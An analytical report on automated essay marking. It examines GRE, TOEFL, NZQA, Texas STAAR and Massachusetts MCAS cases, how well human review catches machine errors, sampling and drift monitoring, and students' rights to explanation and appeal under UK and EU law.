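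These figures also rest on the assumption that human and machine errors are unrelated. That is reasonable when an examiner misses a page or types the wrong number, but not when both are wrong for the same reason, such as overvaluing length. If half of the 300 errors were of this kind and the check never flagged them, it would catch 120 errors and miss 180. Second readings would fall only from 822 to 702, so the university might not notice the problem. Double marking has a similar weakness when colleagues share a prejudice.

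Compression can make a check do more harm than good for the best students. Suppose an essay deserves 76 and the machine gives it 64. A lecturer who correctly gives it 76 is 12 marks away from the machine, which is close to or over the limit for a second reading. One who wrongly gives it 64 matches the machine's mark, so nobody rereads the essay. Before relying on a check, a university should measure separately how many undermarked Firsts it catches.

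### Combining the two marks

The last row of Monaghan and Bridgeman's table is a good argument for contributory scoring. Combining one human mark with e-rater's mark predicted results at the other sitting slightly better than two human marks did, and needed half as many human readings. A combined mark can reduce random human error on every essay, whereas a check uses the machine's mark only to choose which essays to re-mark.

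The advantage over two human markers was only 1.1 percentage points, or about 65 of the 5,950 test takers. It also doesn't show that e-rater recognised good reasoning. People who write long essays with few mistakes in one test probably do so in the next, and human markers tend to reward them both times.

In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, ETS researchers Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for combining human and machine scores, both on each essay and across the writing section. They designed this approach to replace the GRE's procedure of using the machine score only as a check. They compared six ways of calculating the score on six samples of essays, some from live tests and others from special studies.

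Combining human and machine marks saves money when the testing body accepts wider gaps between the two before calling in a second human marker, but this lets more of the machine's bias into the results. If ETS kept its half-point limit, the same essays would exceed it and the cost would be the same.

A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose the machine is 0.45 of a point too generous to one group, as e-rater was on the issue task. Suppose also that human and machine marks both have random errors with a standard deviation of half a point. If the gap between them exceeds the limit, a second person marks the essay and the two human marks are averaged. The group's average then rises by:

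| Limit before a second person marks | Machine only checks | Human and machine marks averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| One point | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.22 |

Using the machine as a check lets in a little bias, even though its mark never enters the result, because generous errors go uncorrected more often than harsh ones. If a human marker is slightly too generous to someone in this group, the machine's mark is usually close enough for the human mark to stand. If the marker is too harsh, the two marks differ too much and a second person usually raises the mark. With a half-point limit, averaging lets in only slightly more bias than checking. With a one-point limit, it lets in about three times as much.

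### What the GRE does now

Two commercial guides for applicants, one from the admissions consultancy Inspira Advantage (2026) and the other PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, say that ETS now averages the human and e-rater scores for a GRE essay if they closely agree. If they don't, both guides say, a second person scores the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. Neither guide says how close the scores have to be.

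ETS's own guides confirm that e-rater marks GRE essays, but not whether its score is averaged with the human score or used only as a check. The *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) says that essays are marked on a six-point scale, "including receiving a score from the e-rater® scoring engine", and the 2026–27 edition of *Interpreting Your GRE Scores* uses the same words. Averaging is the more likely rule, given the 2017 proposal and the two commercial accounts. ETS's 2014 statement that it never averaged human and machine scores describes the procedure at that time, not necessarily the current one.

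The test has also changed since the studies of 2014 and 2017, which examined a score based on two essays. Since September 2023, candidates have written only one. A one-point error on one essay used to move the average by half a point, but it can now move the result by a full point. Results from the two-essay test may therefore make either procedure look safer than it is today.

### Letting the machine mark first

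New Zealand reversed the order for its school writing test. In May 2025 a machine marked every script, and people then re-marked some of them. The head of NZQA described this to the Otago Daily Times as "AI doing the first sweep of marking". This was sole marking, with three triggers for human review:

- The mark was near the boundary between passing and failing.
- The machine reported low confidence, for instance because the writing was repetitive or very short.
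- Only one of the student's two pieces met the criteria, in which case both went to a person.

NZQA hired 43 experienced markers, who marked 20,128 responses, more than 36% of the total, without seeing the machine's marks. If a human mark differed from the machine's, the human mark counted. Roughly 35,000 students received a result from the machine alone.

NZQA chose how much to re-mark by estimating the effect on agreement with human markers. Its chief executive wrote in a March 2025 email that, in a group of 50,000 responses, re-marking the 5,000 closest to the boundary would bring agreement on results to 83%, and re-marking 20,000 would bring it to 93%. On those figures, the additional 15,000 re-marks would bring roughly 5,000 more results into line with a human marker's, or one for every three re-marks. That is a large enough gain to suggest that NZQA was right not to stop at 5,000.

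The remaining 7% would be about 3,500 students. The human marker would be wrong in some of these cases, and two human markers would also disagree on some of these scripts. The 93% was a projection, and NZQA couldn't confirm it from the live marking because most scripts had no human mark. The three triggers would also miss a script that the machine marked far from the boundary with high confidence. In 2026 NZQA partly addressed this by re-marking up to 1,000 scripts with very high or very low marks.

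The main benefit was speed. NZQA expected marking to take five weeks instead of nine, which would give students who had failed more time to prepare for the next sitting. It later reported that automated marking and other improvements had brought results forward by 3.5 to 4.5 weeks in 2025. NZQA paid less for markers, but connecting the new software to its existing systems was expensive, and it expected no overall savings in the short to medium term.

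This design suits a test with a single boundary. Degree classes have boundaries at 40, 50, 60 and 70, and re-marking everything within three marks of one would cover seven marks in every ten. Compression would also lead the machine to place many pieces of work far from the boundary they belonged near. The essay that deserved 76 and got 64 is more than three marks from both 60 and 70, so no person would re-mark it. A university could use this approach more easily for a pass mark, but only if the machine didn't raise failing work well above 40, as the models in the coursework study tended to do.

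NZQA's chief executive was also cautious about extending machine marking. He wrote that the writing test was easier for a machine to mark reliably because it was tightly defined, and that it was too early to judge how widely the method could work in ordinary end-of-year exams. NZQA planned to pilot the method on old scripts from those exams first.

### TOEFL since January 2026

TOEFL has given the machine a larger role. E-rater used to contribute to the essay score alongside a human rater. Since 21 January 2026, ETS's own AI engine has scored the writing and speaking sections, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025).

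People still rate some responses to train the engine and monitor its accuracy, and ETS calls their work a critical component of the process. But ETS doesn't say that a person marks each candidate's writing, and it doesn't specify what would send a response to a person or what share of responses people rate. On this description, the machine is the sole marker for the typical candidate, and people influence that candidate's score only by training and monitoring the engine. New Zealand, by contrast, published the triggers for human marking and the number of scripts that people marked.

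ETS changed the writing tasks at the same time. Candidates now build sentences, write an email and contribute to an academic discussion, all in about 23 minutes. University essays are much longer and more varied, so ETS's decision is weak evidence that a machine could mark them without a human marker.

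## Making human review work and catching errors in live use

Institutions that let a machine mark important work usually promise that a person will check it. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou calls this the standard reassurance. She and two colleagues tested whether teachers would correct a machine's mistake.

### Teachers checking a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a short student exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Each of the five answers was labelled correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 in one version, which had four correct answers, and 2 in the other, which had only one. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had proposed the 5, and told the rest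 that an AI system had. They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

| Proposed mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average remaining gap, "colleague" | Average remaining gap, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their average correction was 0.20 of a mark, or 14%, smaller. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics raised the estimated difference to 0.30, or 22%, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.50. When the mark was too generous, the AI label made no measurable difference, but that estimate was much less precise, so the experiment could have missed an effect of the same size.

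Teachers also corrected surprisingly little under either label. The proposed mark was always 3 marks from the fair one, and the teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 marks away on average, even though they had a list of the right and wrong answers.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak because they asked teachers for their opinions only after the marking. The paper is also inconsistent about those opinions. It links the AI label to higher perceived ability in one place, but reports elsewhere that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions.

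The extra deference to a harsh AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The estimates for different groups overlap, so these differences are uncertain. Still, a university shouldn't assume that the staff most confident with technology will make the best reviewers.

The setting was artificial. Half the teachers finished the survey in about seven minutes, each marked only one exercise, no real student got the result, and the only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity. Teachers might check more carefully when a student's result depends on it. But the errors were much easier to find than those in a long essay, where a reviewer has to judge the argument without a list of right and wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that human review can fail, though the 22% is not a reliable estimate of how much worse reviewers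 of university essays would do.

### Anchoring and blind marking

People tend to keep their judgements close to a number they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. A simple model of a reviewer is:

final mark = reviewer's own mark + w × (mark shown − reviewer's own mark)

The reviewer's own mark is the one they would have given without seeing another. The value of w runs from 0, where the mark shown has no influence, to 1, where the reviewer accepts it. If the Greek teachers would have given the fair mark on their own, w was between about 0.46 and 0.64. This estimate is rough because Goulas and colleagues had no group of teachers who marked without seeing a proposed mark, and some teachers may simply have disagreed with the fair mark.

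Suppose an essay deserves 72 and a machine has compressed its mark to 63. A reviewer with a w of 0.5 would raise it to 67.5. That is a substantial correction, but the student would still get a 2:1 instead of a First.

Anchoring also makes the machine look more accurate than it is. If the university used the reviewed marks to check the machine's accuracy, it would find an error of 4.5 marks when the true error was 9. A low rate of corrections is therefore poor evidence of good machine marking, since it could also mean that reviewers accept whatever mark the machine gives.

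Blind parallel marking avoids this problem because the person marks the essay without seeing the machine's mark, as in New Zealand's re-marking of scripts near the pass boundary. A university could also show reviewers the machine's mark after they record their own, which might help them notice a page they had missed. It should still keep the reviewer's original mark, because only that mark can serve as independent evidence.

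If a person properly marks every essay, the machine saves no marking time. Marking 10,000 essays at 20 minutes each takes about 3,330 hours. Reviewers who saw the machine's mark and spent five minutes on each essay would need only about 830 hours, but the machine's mark would influence theirs and they would have little time to follow an argument. In the same 830 hours, they could mark 2,500 essays blind. The other 7,500 would go unread, but the university would have a sound estimate of how often the machine was wrong and could extend the marking if the results were bad. An institution that wants to save time therefore has to accept that people will not independently check every mark, and choose carefully which ones they do check.

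### Sampling in live use

The Texas state school tests, known as STAAR, are a well-documented example of monitoring. In spring 2024 an automated engine scored 9.7 million written answers in reading and language arts. People also scored about 28% of them, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. These people didn't see the engine's scores, and their own scores counted. Answers reached them in three ways:

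- Software picked about 10% at random.
- The engine flagged unusual vocabulary or scores.
- The engine had low confidence in its score.

The confidence figure came from a separate statistical model, trained on answers with both human and machine scores to predict whether the two would match. The tenth of answers with the lowest confidence went to human scorers. The engine performed poorly on these answers, so the flags were useful, unlike the language models' own confidence ratings in the coursework study.

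Even good flags miss some errors, because a machine can assign a wrong score with high confidence. The random sample is meant to catch these errors.

The random sample in Texas left out essays that the engine had automatically given a zero. The engine did this to essays of eight words or fewer, and to those in which at least 80% of the text matched the reading passage, question or directions. These and a few similar rules gave a zero to almost 16% of third-grade essays, and the agency did not send those essays to human scorers. Most probably deserved a zero, but if a rule had gone wrong, the agreement figures would not have shown it. The agency could have checked by having people read a small random sample of the automatic zeros.

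The size of the sample determines which faults an institution is likely to find:

chance of reading at least one affected script = 1 − (1 − share sampled)^(number affected)

A sampling percentage that works for a state test with millions of answers can be far too low for a university module. If a fault affects 5 of a module's 150 essays, a 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including at least one of them, while a 50% sample has a 97% chance. With a 10% sample, the chance reaches 95% only when about 29 essays are affected.

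Small samples are also poor at detecting a gradual shift. If the gaps between human and machine marks have a standard deviation of 6.3, as estimated for the Cambridge coursework, the average gap on 15 essays is uncertain by about 3.2 marks in either direction. A machine's marks could fall by an average of two without anyone noticing. With 50 essays, the uncertainty falls to about 1.7 marks.

### Seeded scripts and drift

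A random sample can show that human and machine marks differ more than they used to, but not why. The machine may have changed, the human markers may have become stricter, or the new students may write differently, as the Pearson candidates did when they switched to new templates.

Seeded scripts, which have agreed marks, help to identify the cause. English exam boards already mix them into examiners' work, and a university can give the same scripts to its scoring model. The university should keep them away from anyone who trains the model, because a model trained on them will look stable even if its marking of other scripts has changed.

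| Machine's marks on seeded scripts | People's marks on seeded scripts | Gap on new scripts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Changed | The model, prompt or software |
| Same | Changed | Changed | The human markers |
| Same | Same | Changed | The students' writing or the questions |

Seeds can also test reviewers who see the machine's mark. The university gives them a few scripts with deliberately wrong machine marks and counts how many they correct, as the Greek experiment did. It has to remove these scripts before releasing results, and it should include both marks that are too high and marks that are too low, since reviewers may be better at spotting one than the other.

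Before marking begins, the university should decide how large a change will make it stop. Otherwise staff waiting for results will be tempted to explain away a week of bad monitoring figures. In Texas, staff reviewed four monitoring reports every day during testing. The state's education agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer if the engine no longer matches human scoring well enough.

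### Revalidating a changed model

Texas also retrains its engine during each round of testing. The engine starts with a model trained on answers from earlier tests. Developers then retrain it on the first human scores from the current random sample, holding back about 15% of that sample for testing, and use the new model to rescore every answer. The Texas Education Agency does this because the new model reflects how current students write and how current scorers mark. Rescoring every answer also means that a student's result doesn't depend on which version of the model first scored it.

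If this year's human scorers are harsher than last year's, an engine retrained on their scores will become harsher too, and the two will still agree. The institution would need seeded scripts from earlier years to notice the change.

A university that uses a supplier's language model should ask for a fixed version and test any replacement on the same scripts before switching. If the changes in mark have a standard deviation of 4 marks, 100 scripts are enough to measure the average change to within about 0.8 of a mark. The university should also count how many scripts move to another degree class, because many can move even when the average barely changes.

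Comparing the two versions shows how much the marks have changed, but not whether the new ones are better. To check that, the university needs recent human-marked essays that nobody used to adjust the new version. It should also repeat its tests of fairness and manipulation. If the supplier makes a change halfway through marking, the university should re-mark the whole year group with one version.

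Changes to the prompt, the rubric or the software that reads students' files need testing too. Even a good model can't mark text it doesn't receive, which happened in New Zealand when part of some students' answers went missing.

### The Massachusetts essays

In 2025, automated scoring gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests, known as MCAS. An elementary school teacher in Lowell discovered the problem in mid-July, when the state gave districts preliminary results to check and the teacher noticed three essays whose scores looked wrong, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a report by Boston.com. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay got zero out of seven, but the district's assistant superintendent thought it deserved a six.

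The district reported the problem to the state education department. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department said the problem was resolved in early August. Cognia or the department also rechecked the distribution of scores in random batches of essays. Full reports usually reach families in the autumn, so the correction probably came before most students saw a final score.

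The state blamed a temporary technical issue and did not explain further. It said the errors affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays is an average of nearly ten per district.

People were already checking some of the machine's work. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a machine gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and people also score 10% of the essays. In grade 10, every essay gets both a machine and a human score. If the 10% was a random sample and the fault was spread evenly, people would have scored about 140 of the affected essays before the teacher reported the problem.

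Those 140 essays would have been hard to spot in the overall figures. They would make up less than 0.2% of 75,000 double-scored essays, and even if each score was six points too low, the average would fall by only about 0.01 of a point. The Lowell official suggested that checking 10% might not be enough. A larger sample would help, and so would a rule that someone immediately investigates every very large disagreement, such as a zero from the machine and a six from a person, even when overall agreement is excellent.

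### The dispute in Texas

Texas began using its scoring engine in December 2023, after a redesign of the STAAR tests added many more written answers. Students in the first round got an unusual number of zeros. The state agency attributed this to a different mix of students, many of whom were retaking the test, and told The Texas Tribune (2024) that the new scoring method was not responsible. It also noted that under the new rules an answer could get a zero for lacking structure or evidence, even if it addressed the question. In Dallas, the superintendent told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students, depending on grade, got zeros on written answers.

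Weaker students, stricter rules and a faulty engine would each produce a high number of zeros, so the number alone doesn't show who was right. To tell these causes apart, people would have to mark a random sample of the same answers under the new rules without seeing the engine's scores. The agency did this in spring 2024, and the engine met its standards on every question. This is reassuring about the engine's scores in general, but the sample excluded the automatic zeros.

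School districts turned to rescoring, in which a person marks the answer again. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests for the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, about 21% of those submitted.

This doesn't mean that 21% of scores were wrong, since districts choose which tests to submit and the agency never lowers a score on review. If two careful markers give the same score 60% of the time, and the second is otherwise as likely to go higher as lower, rescoring would raise 20% of scores even if the original marking was sound.

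Menchaca reports that a machine had originally given 58% of the scores that were later raised and people had given the other 42%, although people score only about a quarter of answers overall. Human scores therefore seem to have been raised more often than their share would suggest. But people score many of the hardest answers, and nobody can compare the error rates without knowing how many machine and human scores the districts submitted.

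Some results from Dallas are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025) reports that the district submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025 and that 35% of the scores rose. Among about 450 third-grade tests, 85% rose, and nearly 40% rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across Texas, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted rose. Increases this large and common deserved an investigation, even though districts may have become good at picking out doubtful scores. Two people could have marked a random sample of third-grade essays blind, including the automatic zeros, to find out whether the problem went beyond the tests districts submitted.

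At one Dallas high school, the corrections raised 22 of 59 submitted scores, and seven students went from failing their English test to passing it. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in a class period with the basketball team. Test results also determine Texas schools' ratings. Arlington's superintendent said a problem with the rescoring had made the district's 2025 ratings inaccurate, and the district appealed, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. In December 2025, 38 Arlington schools received higher scores, and some of their ratings rose by a whole letter, The Austin Chronicle reports.

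Five districts had sued the state's education commissioner in 2024 to stop publication of that year's ratings, partly because of the scoring engine, and 28 more joined them. Texas's Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the case in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The court said that rescoring can establish whether a machine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. The state had called testing experts who supported the engine, and the districts had called none. But the court decided the case on the commissioner's immunity from suit, so its ruling is not a scientific endorsement of the engine.

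Texas is unlikely to go back to marking everything by hand, mainly because of the cost. Its education agency estimates that human scoring would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, and the state has to report results within 21 days. Rescoring is a poor substitute for monitoring because it reaches only students whose school or parents ask for it, and whoever asks must pay $50 if the score doesn't rise. A principal in Dallas told a newspaper that few parents at his school, where most families have low incomes, would take that risk.

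The agency also runs its own annual review, so students can gain credit without anyone having to ask. In 2026, about 27,200 students received extra credit for answers of a word or short phrase, according to The Texas Tribune. Experts had reread answers that didn't fit the original marking rules, and a student who typed "ferst" for "first", for example, could then get the credit. The essay engine had not marked these answers, so this was not a failure of automated essay scoring.

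## Who answers for a machine mark, and how a student can challenge it

In Texas, a school or parent can have a person rescore a pupil's doubtful answer. Besides offering a second score, a university that uses a machine to mark essays should be able to give a reason for each mark, offer a fair way to contest it and name somebody who is responsible for it.

### Explaining the mark

Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, told MPs in January 2026 that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). A student who asks this may want to know what in the essay justifies a 58, or how the machine produced that number.

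An expert can explain how a feature-based engine arrived at a mark, but not how a language model did. The model can write a justification, but this may not describe how the mark arose. A justification written after the mark can't have contributed to it. One written first may influence the mark, because the model continues from its own text, but the essay's length or style may also influence the mark without appearing in the justification.

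A university can test whether the model's reasons for a mark are good evidence for it. It could tell the model that an essay it had given 58 had received 68, and ask it to justify the higher mark. If the new justification is just as convincing, neither is good evidence for its mark. The university could also test a stated reason by changing the essay. If the model says that an essay lost marks for ignoring counterarguments, someone could add a good one and have the model mark both versions several times. If repeat marks have a standard deviation of 2, ten runs of each version will measure the change to within about 1.8 marks. If the mark doesn't rise, the missing counterargument probably had little effect on the original mark.

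Lecturers can't fully explain their own marks either, but they can reread an essay, answer questions about it and take responsibility for their answers. The most practical solution is for a person to read the essay and write reasons for the mark that they accept. These reasons would explain why the essay deserves its mark, and the university shouldn't present them as an account of how the machine produced it. If the person can't find good reasons for the mark, it should change.

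### Contesting the mark

A student who challenges a machine mark needs a person to mark the essay, preferably without seeing the machine's mark. Running the essay through the same model again would probably repeat the first error, because repeat marks usually agree closely.

In school exams, students can already ask for a second human review. Bauckham warned that this system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the main marker. One likely difficulty is that a machine repeats its errors. A page overlooked by a lecturer affects one student, but if an appeal shows that the machine marks plain prose too low, everyone who writes plainly has the same complaint, including those who didn't appeal. The university would then have to find similar essays and re-mark them.

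Appeals also correct errors in only one direction, because students whose marks are too high have no reason to complain. Many students whose marks are too low won't know it, since a 64 looks normal to a student whose essay deserved a 76. A university therefore can't use a low number of appeals as evidence that its machine marks well.

### Who is responsible

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has warned that companies remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). One of its directors said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The warning was about AI agents and personal data, not unfair marks, but a student's position is similar. The university awards the degree,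 so the student can hold the university to account, whatever it has agreed with its supplier.

Two people in the university probably need to share responsibility for machine marks. An examiner for each module needs the authority to change a mark. Someone else has to answer for the whole system, keep its test results and be able to stop it. Without this second person, examiners could keep correcting individual marks while nobody fixed the fault that caused the errors.

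### Academic judgement

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). It received more than 4,000 new complaints in 2025, according to its *Scheme Consultation* (2026). But the Higher Education Act 2004 prevents the OIA from reviewing matters of academic judgement.

The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". This normally includes marks and degree classes, but not the facts of a case, the fairness of the procedure, evidence of bias or opinions outside an academic's competence. A student therefore can't ask the OIA to decide that a 58 should have been a 62, but can complain that the marker never received the last three pages.

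The courts take a similar view. In *Academic judgement?*, Jim Dickinson (2025), an associate editor at the higher education policy website Wonkhe, describes a 2000 judgment involving the University of Lincolnshire and Humberside. It put the question of what mark a student deserves in the same class as religious and aesthetic questions. In a comment on the article, David Palfreyman, who has written about the legal future of academic judgement, added that judges defer to such judgement only when it is properly exercised. Examiners need not be outstanding, but they must be reasonably competent and unbiased, and the exam board must be able to add up the marks.

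### Could machine marking forfeit the protection?

Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that universities could lose legal protection for their marks if they use AI to mark. The law protects a mark because an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) can investigate whether anyone did so, because that is a question of fact. If a language model chose the mark, there may be no expert opinion to protect.

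He doubts that asking an academic to approve the mark solves the problem. He points to anchoring and to the Greek experiment, and adds that the university saves time only if the academic doesn't redo the thinking, in which case the judgement is no longer the academic's.

The OIA's published rules support much of this. They say only that marks "normally" involve academic judgement, which leaves room for exceptions, and they allow facts and procedures to be reviewed. The definition in the University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* refers to the knowledge and expertise of university staff and external examiners, and a language model is neither. But no rule says that a mark loses its protection when a machine helps to produce it, and a university could argue that its experts exercised their judgement when they tested the machine and approved its use. That is a weaker claim, because judging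 that a system usually marks well isn't the same as judging a particular essay.

*AI and academic misconduct* (OIA, July 2025) summarises the closest case. An MBA student complained that the feedback on their dissertation was too generic and that a detection tool had identified part of the feedback as AI-generated. The university denied using AI. The OIA found it reasonable for the university to rely more on the marker's account of how they had marked the work than on an unreliable detector. It treated the quality of the feedback as academic judgement and rejected the complaint. It also noted that two people had marked the dissertation and that an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

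The case helps Dickinson in one respect, because the OIA was willing to consider how the marking was done. But the case doesn't establish what would happen if a university admitted that a machine had chosen the mark. The marker could then no longer say that they had decided the mark themselves, but the university might still be able to point to second marking and an external examiner. There is little other evidence. The OIA has said that it sees few complaints involving AI, and that almost all of those concern students accused of misusing it.

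Even if a university lost the protection, the student wouldn't necessarily get a higher mark. The OIA would still lack expertise in the subject, so it would probably recommend that a person mark the essay. Re-marking one essay takes little time, but if the whole procedure was unfair, every student on the module could make the same complaint, and re-marking 150 essays at 20 minutes each would take 50 hours.

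### When signing off counts as judging

Universities usually reply that the person who signs off the mark has made the judgement. Dickinson quotes a vice-provost who said that judgement stays "firmly with the educator". Sarpong, in *AI no substitute for human judgement?*, describes academics who use their professional judgement to review and refine the AI's critiques. He thinks this would improve quality and consistency, because nobody can analyse a long pile of scripts to the same standard throughout.

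Moderators already do something similar when they see a colleague's mark and decide whether to accept it, and nobody says they have failed to exercise academic judgement. Human marking can also be hurried. Dickinson recalls academics complaining about workload models that allowed 15 minutes to read, mark and comment on a 2,000-word essay. If a mark made that quickly counts as expert judgement, it is hard to see why a careful review of a machine's mark shouldn't.

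However, a moderator checks another expert's opinion, while someone reviewing a machine's mark may be the only expert involved. The reply is therefore convincing when that person has read the essay and could have given it a different mark, but not when they have approved a column of 150 numbers. Sarpong accepts that his approach might not save much human time, so a university can't rely on it both to protect its academic judgement and to cut its marking costs.

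The University of Leicester argues that an implicit contract entitles students to assessment by "trained, human experts", according to Times Higher Education's *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers*. The article calls such commitments laudable but hypocritical, given the long disputes over academics' pay and conditions. The criticism is fair, but it supports giving markers more time as much as it supports letting them use a machine.

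A university that relies on sign-off should keep evidence of it. The reviewer's own mark, recorded before they saw the machine's, would be much more persuasive than a ticked box.

The OIA is also rewriting its rules. According to Dickinson's *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA's drive for simplicity*, the draft would define academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make. This wording seems to help students who object to a machine's mark. But the draft includes less about what falls outside academic judgement, and it cuts the time limit for a complaint from twelve months to six. The OIA's board was due to consider the consultation results before the end of 2026, and any new rules should take effect in autumn 2027, according to IHE's *Response to OIA Scheme consultation* (2026).

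### Data protection law

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still restricts important decisions that a machine makes about a person without meaningful human involvement (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The UK has relaxed its version through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

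These rules therefore do not prevent a UK university from letting a machine mark most essays alone. If a marking decision is significant, the university must give students information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Information Commissioner's Office's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists awarding grades among the things that may make a decision significant. A mark that fails a student on a module would probably qualify. One essay worth an eighteenth of a degree might not, unless the student is close to a boundary. The draft says that an organisation should protect everyone if it can't reliably separate the people seriously affected from the rest. A university usually can't tell them apart when it releases the mark, because it doesn't yet know the student's other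 results.

Under the draft, human involvement is meaningful only if a suitably trained person considers the relevant information and has the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Designing the system doesn't count. Neither do occasional spot checks, because nobody looks at the decisions in between. The table shows how these tests apply to some ways of marking.

| Arrangement | Is a person meaningfully involved? |
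|---|---|
| The machine marks alone | No |
| People re-mark a random 10% before release | Only for that 10% |
| A person approves a list of marks without reading the essays | Probably not |
| A person reads each essay and can change the machine's mark | Yes, if they really consider changing it |
| A formula averages a human mark and a machine mark | Unclear, unless a person can override the average |
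| A person marks and the machine flags doubtful marks | Yes |

Under this test, the New Zealand students marked only by the machine would have received solely automated decisions. New Zealand has its own law, so this is only a comparison.

The Act is stricter about sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. A solely automated decision that relies even partly on such data needs the person's explicit consent. Without it, the decision must serve a substantial public interest and either have a basis in law or be necessary for a contract. History essays will rarely raise the problem, but a trainee nurse's reflective essay might if it discusses the student's own illness. It is debatable whether the mark would then rely on health data, and the simplest solution is to have a person mark such work.

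The guidance was not final in late 2026. The ICO published a draft on 31 March and said in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that the guidance would inform a statutory code. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The Act is in force, but the regulator's view of what counts as meaningful involvement could change.

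Data protection law and the OIA's rules also set different requirements. A university that lets a machine mark alone could comply with the 2025 Act by offering a human re-mark to anyone who asks, but the OIA might still find that no expert had judged the original essays. After a re-mark, the university could more confidently claim academic judgement for the new mark, because an expert would have assessed the essay.

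### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. This includes essay scoring at every level of education, and the Act can affect a university outside the EU if people use the system's results in the EU.

The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The system also has to keep logs and be suitably accurate. The institution using the system has to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and tell students that it is being used to help make decisions about them. A university that turns a general chatbot into an essay marker may count as the developer, and would then take on the developer's heavier duties as well as its own.

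The Act's high-risk category excludes some systems that look for deviations from earlier decisions without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment. One example in its preamble is software that checks a teacher's past grading for inconsistencies. A system that only flags doubtful human marks could qualify for this exception if people properly review what it flags, but one that contributes to the mark almost certainly couldn't. The exception also doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so a university would need legal advice before relying on it.

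These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in education and several other fields, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The law kept the Act's risk-based approach, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's notice *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the law extended the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. This could make it easier to test whether a machine treats ethnic groups or disabled students fairly, which a university can't do without knowing which students belong to these groups.

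The delay to the end of 2027 doesn't affect the GDPR, which already applies to marking done solely by machine at universities in the EU.

### Sending students' work to a supplier

A university that marks essays with a commercial model usually sends them to another company. An essay may contain personal information even without a name on it, particularly if the student writes about a placement or their family. According to the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance requires an impact assessment before automated decision-making that is likely to put people at high risk.

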